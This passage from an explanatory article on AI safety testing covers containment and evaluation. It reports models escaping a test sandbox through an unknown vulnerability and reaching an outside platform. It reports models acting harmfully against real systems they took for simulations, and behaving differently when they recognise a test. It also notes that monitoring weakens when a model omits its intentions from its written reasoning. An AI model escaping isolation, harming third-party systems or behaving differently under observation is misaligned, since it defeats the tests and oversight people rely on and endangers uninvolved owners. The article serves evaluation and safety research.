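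OpenAI's isolation failed for a different reason. In July, its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A car can't make the road icy, but a capable model may be able to break out of the isolation it is assumed to have. Anyone who relies on that isolation therefore has to show that the model can't escape it. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to escape its research systems, which can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. The company also concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

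### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful evidence only if the system behaves the same way in the test and in use. Engineers rarely have to worry that a car will brake for a dummy only because it has detected that it is being tested. But a language model can often detect clues that it is being tested, and its behaviour may depend on them.

After the incidents, Anthropic tested this by recreating the Mythos 5 case as a simulation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that concerned the company. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

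These models might behave better if they believed their targets were real, but they can be wrong about whether they are. Mythos 5 treated a system date in 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation, when the date was correct and the model was on the open internet. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that its target might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic later questioned the model, it described the real system as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise the other 21%.

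If a model can recognise tests, their results can overstate or understate how often it causes harm in use. For example, a model might act harmfully in 20% of the situations it takes for simulations and in none of those it takes for real. If it recognises every test and mistakes one real situation in 100 for a simulation, testers will measure a harm rate of 20%, but the rate in use will be 0.2%. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test and acts harmfully in 20% of other situations would show no harm in the same tests, but would cause harm far more often in use than the first model.

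OpenAI's proposed guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds above which work would stop. Counting how often a model writes that it is in a test gives only a minimum, because it might recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI notes a similar problem with monitoring, which is less reliable when a model leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning.

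This makes one of the most useful requirements after the July incidents hard to test:

> The model shall stop as soon as it has evidence that its target is a real system outside the exercise.

To test this safely, engineers have to build a fake target that the model mistakes for a real one. If the model identifies the target as fake and continues, the test doesn't show what it would do to a real company. Engineers could avoid that problem by using a real target, but they would need the owner's permission and would have to keep it hidden from the model.
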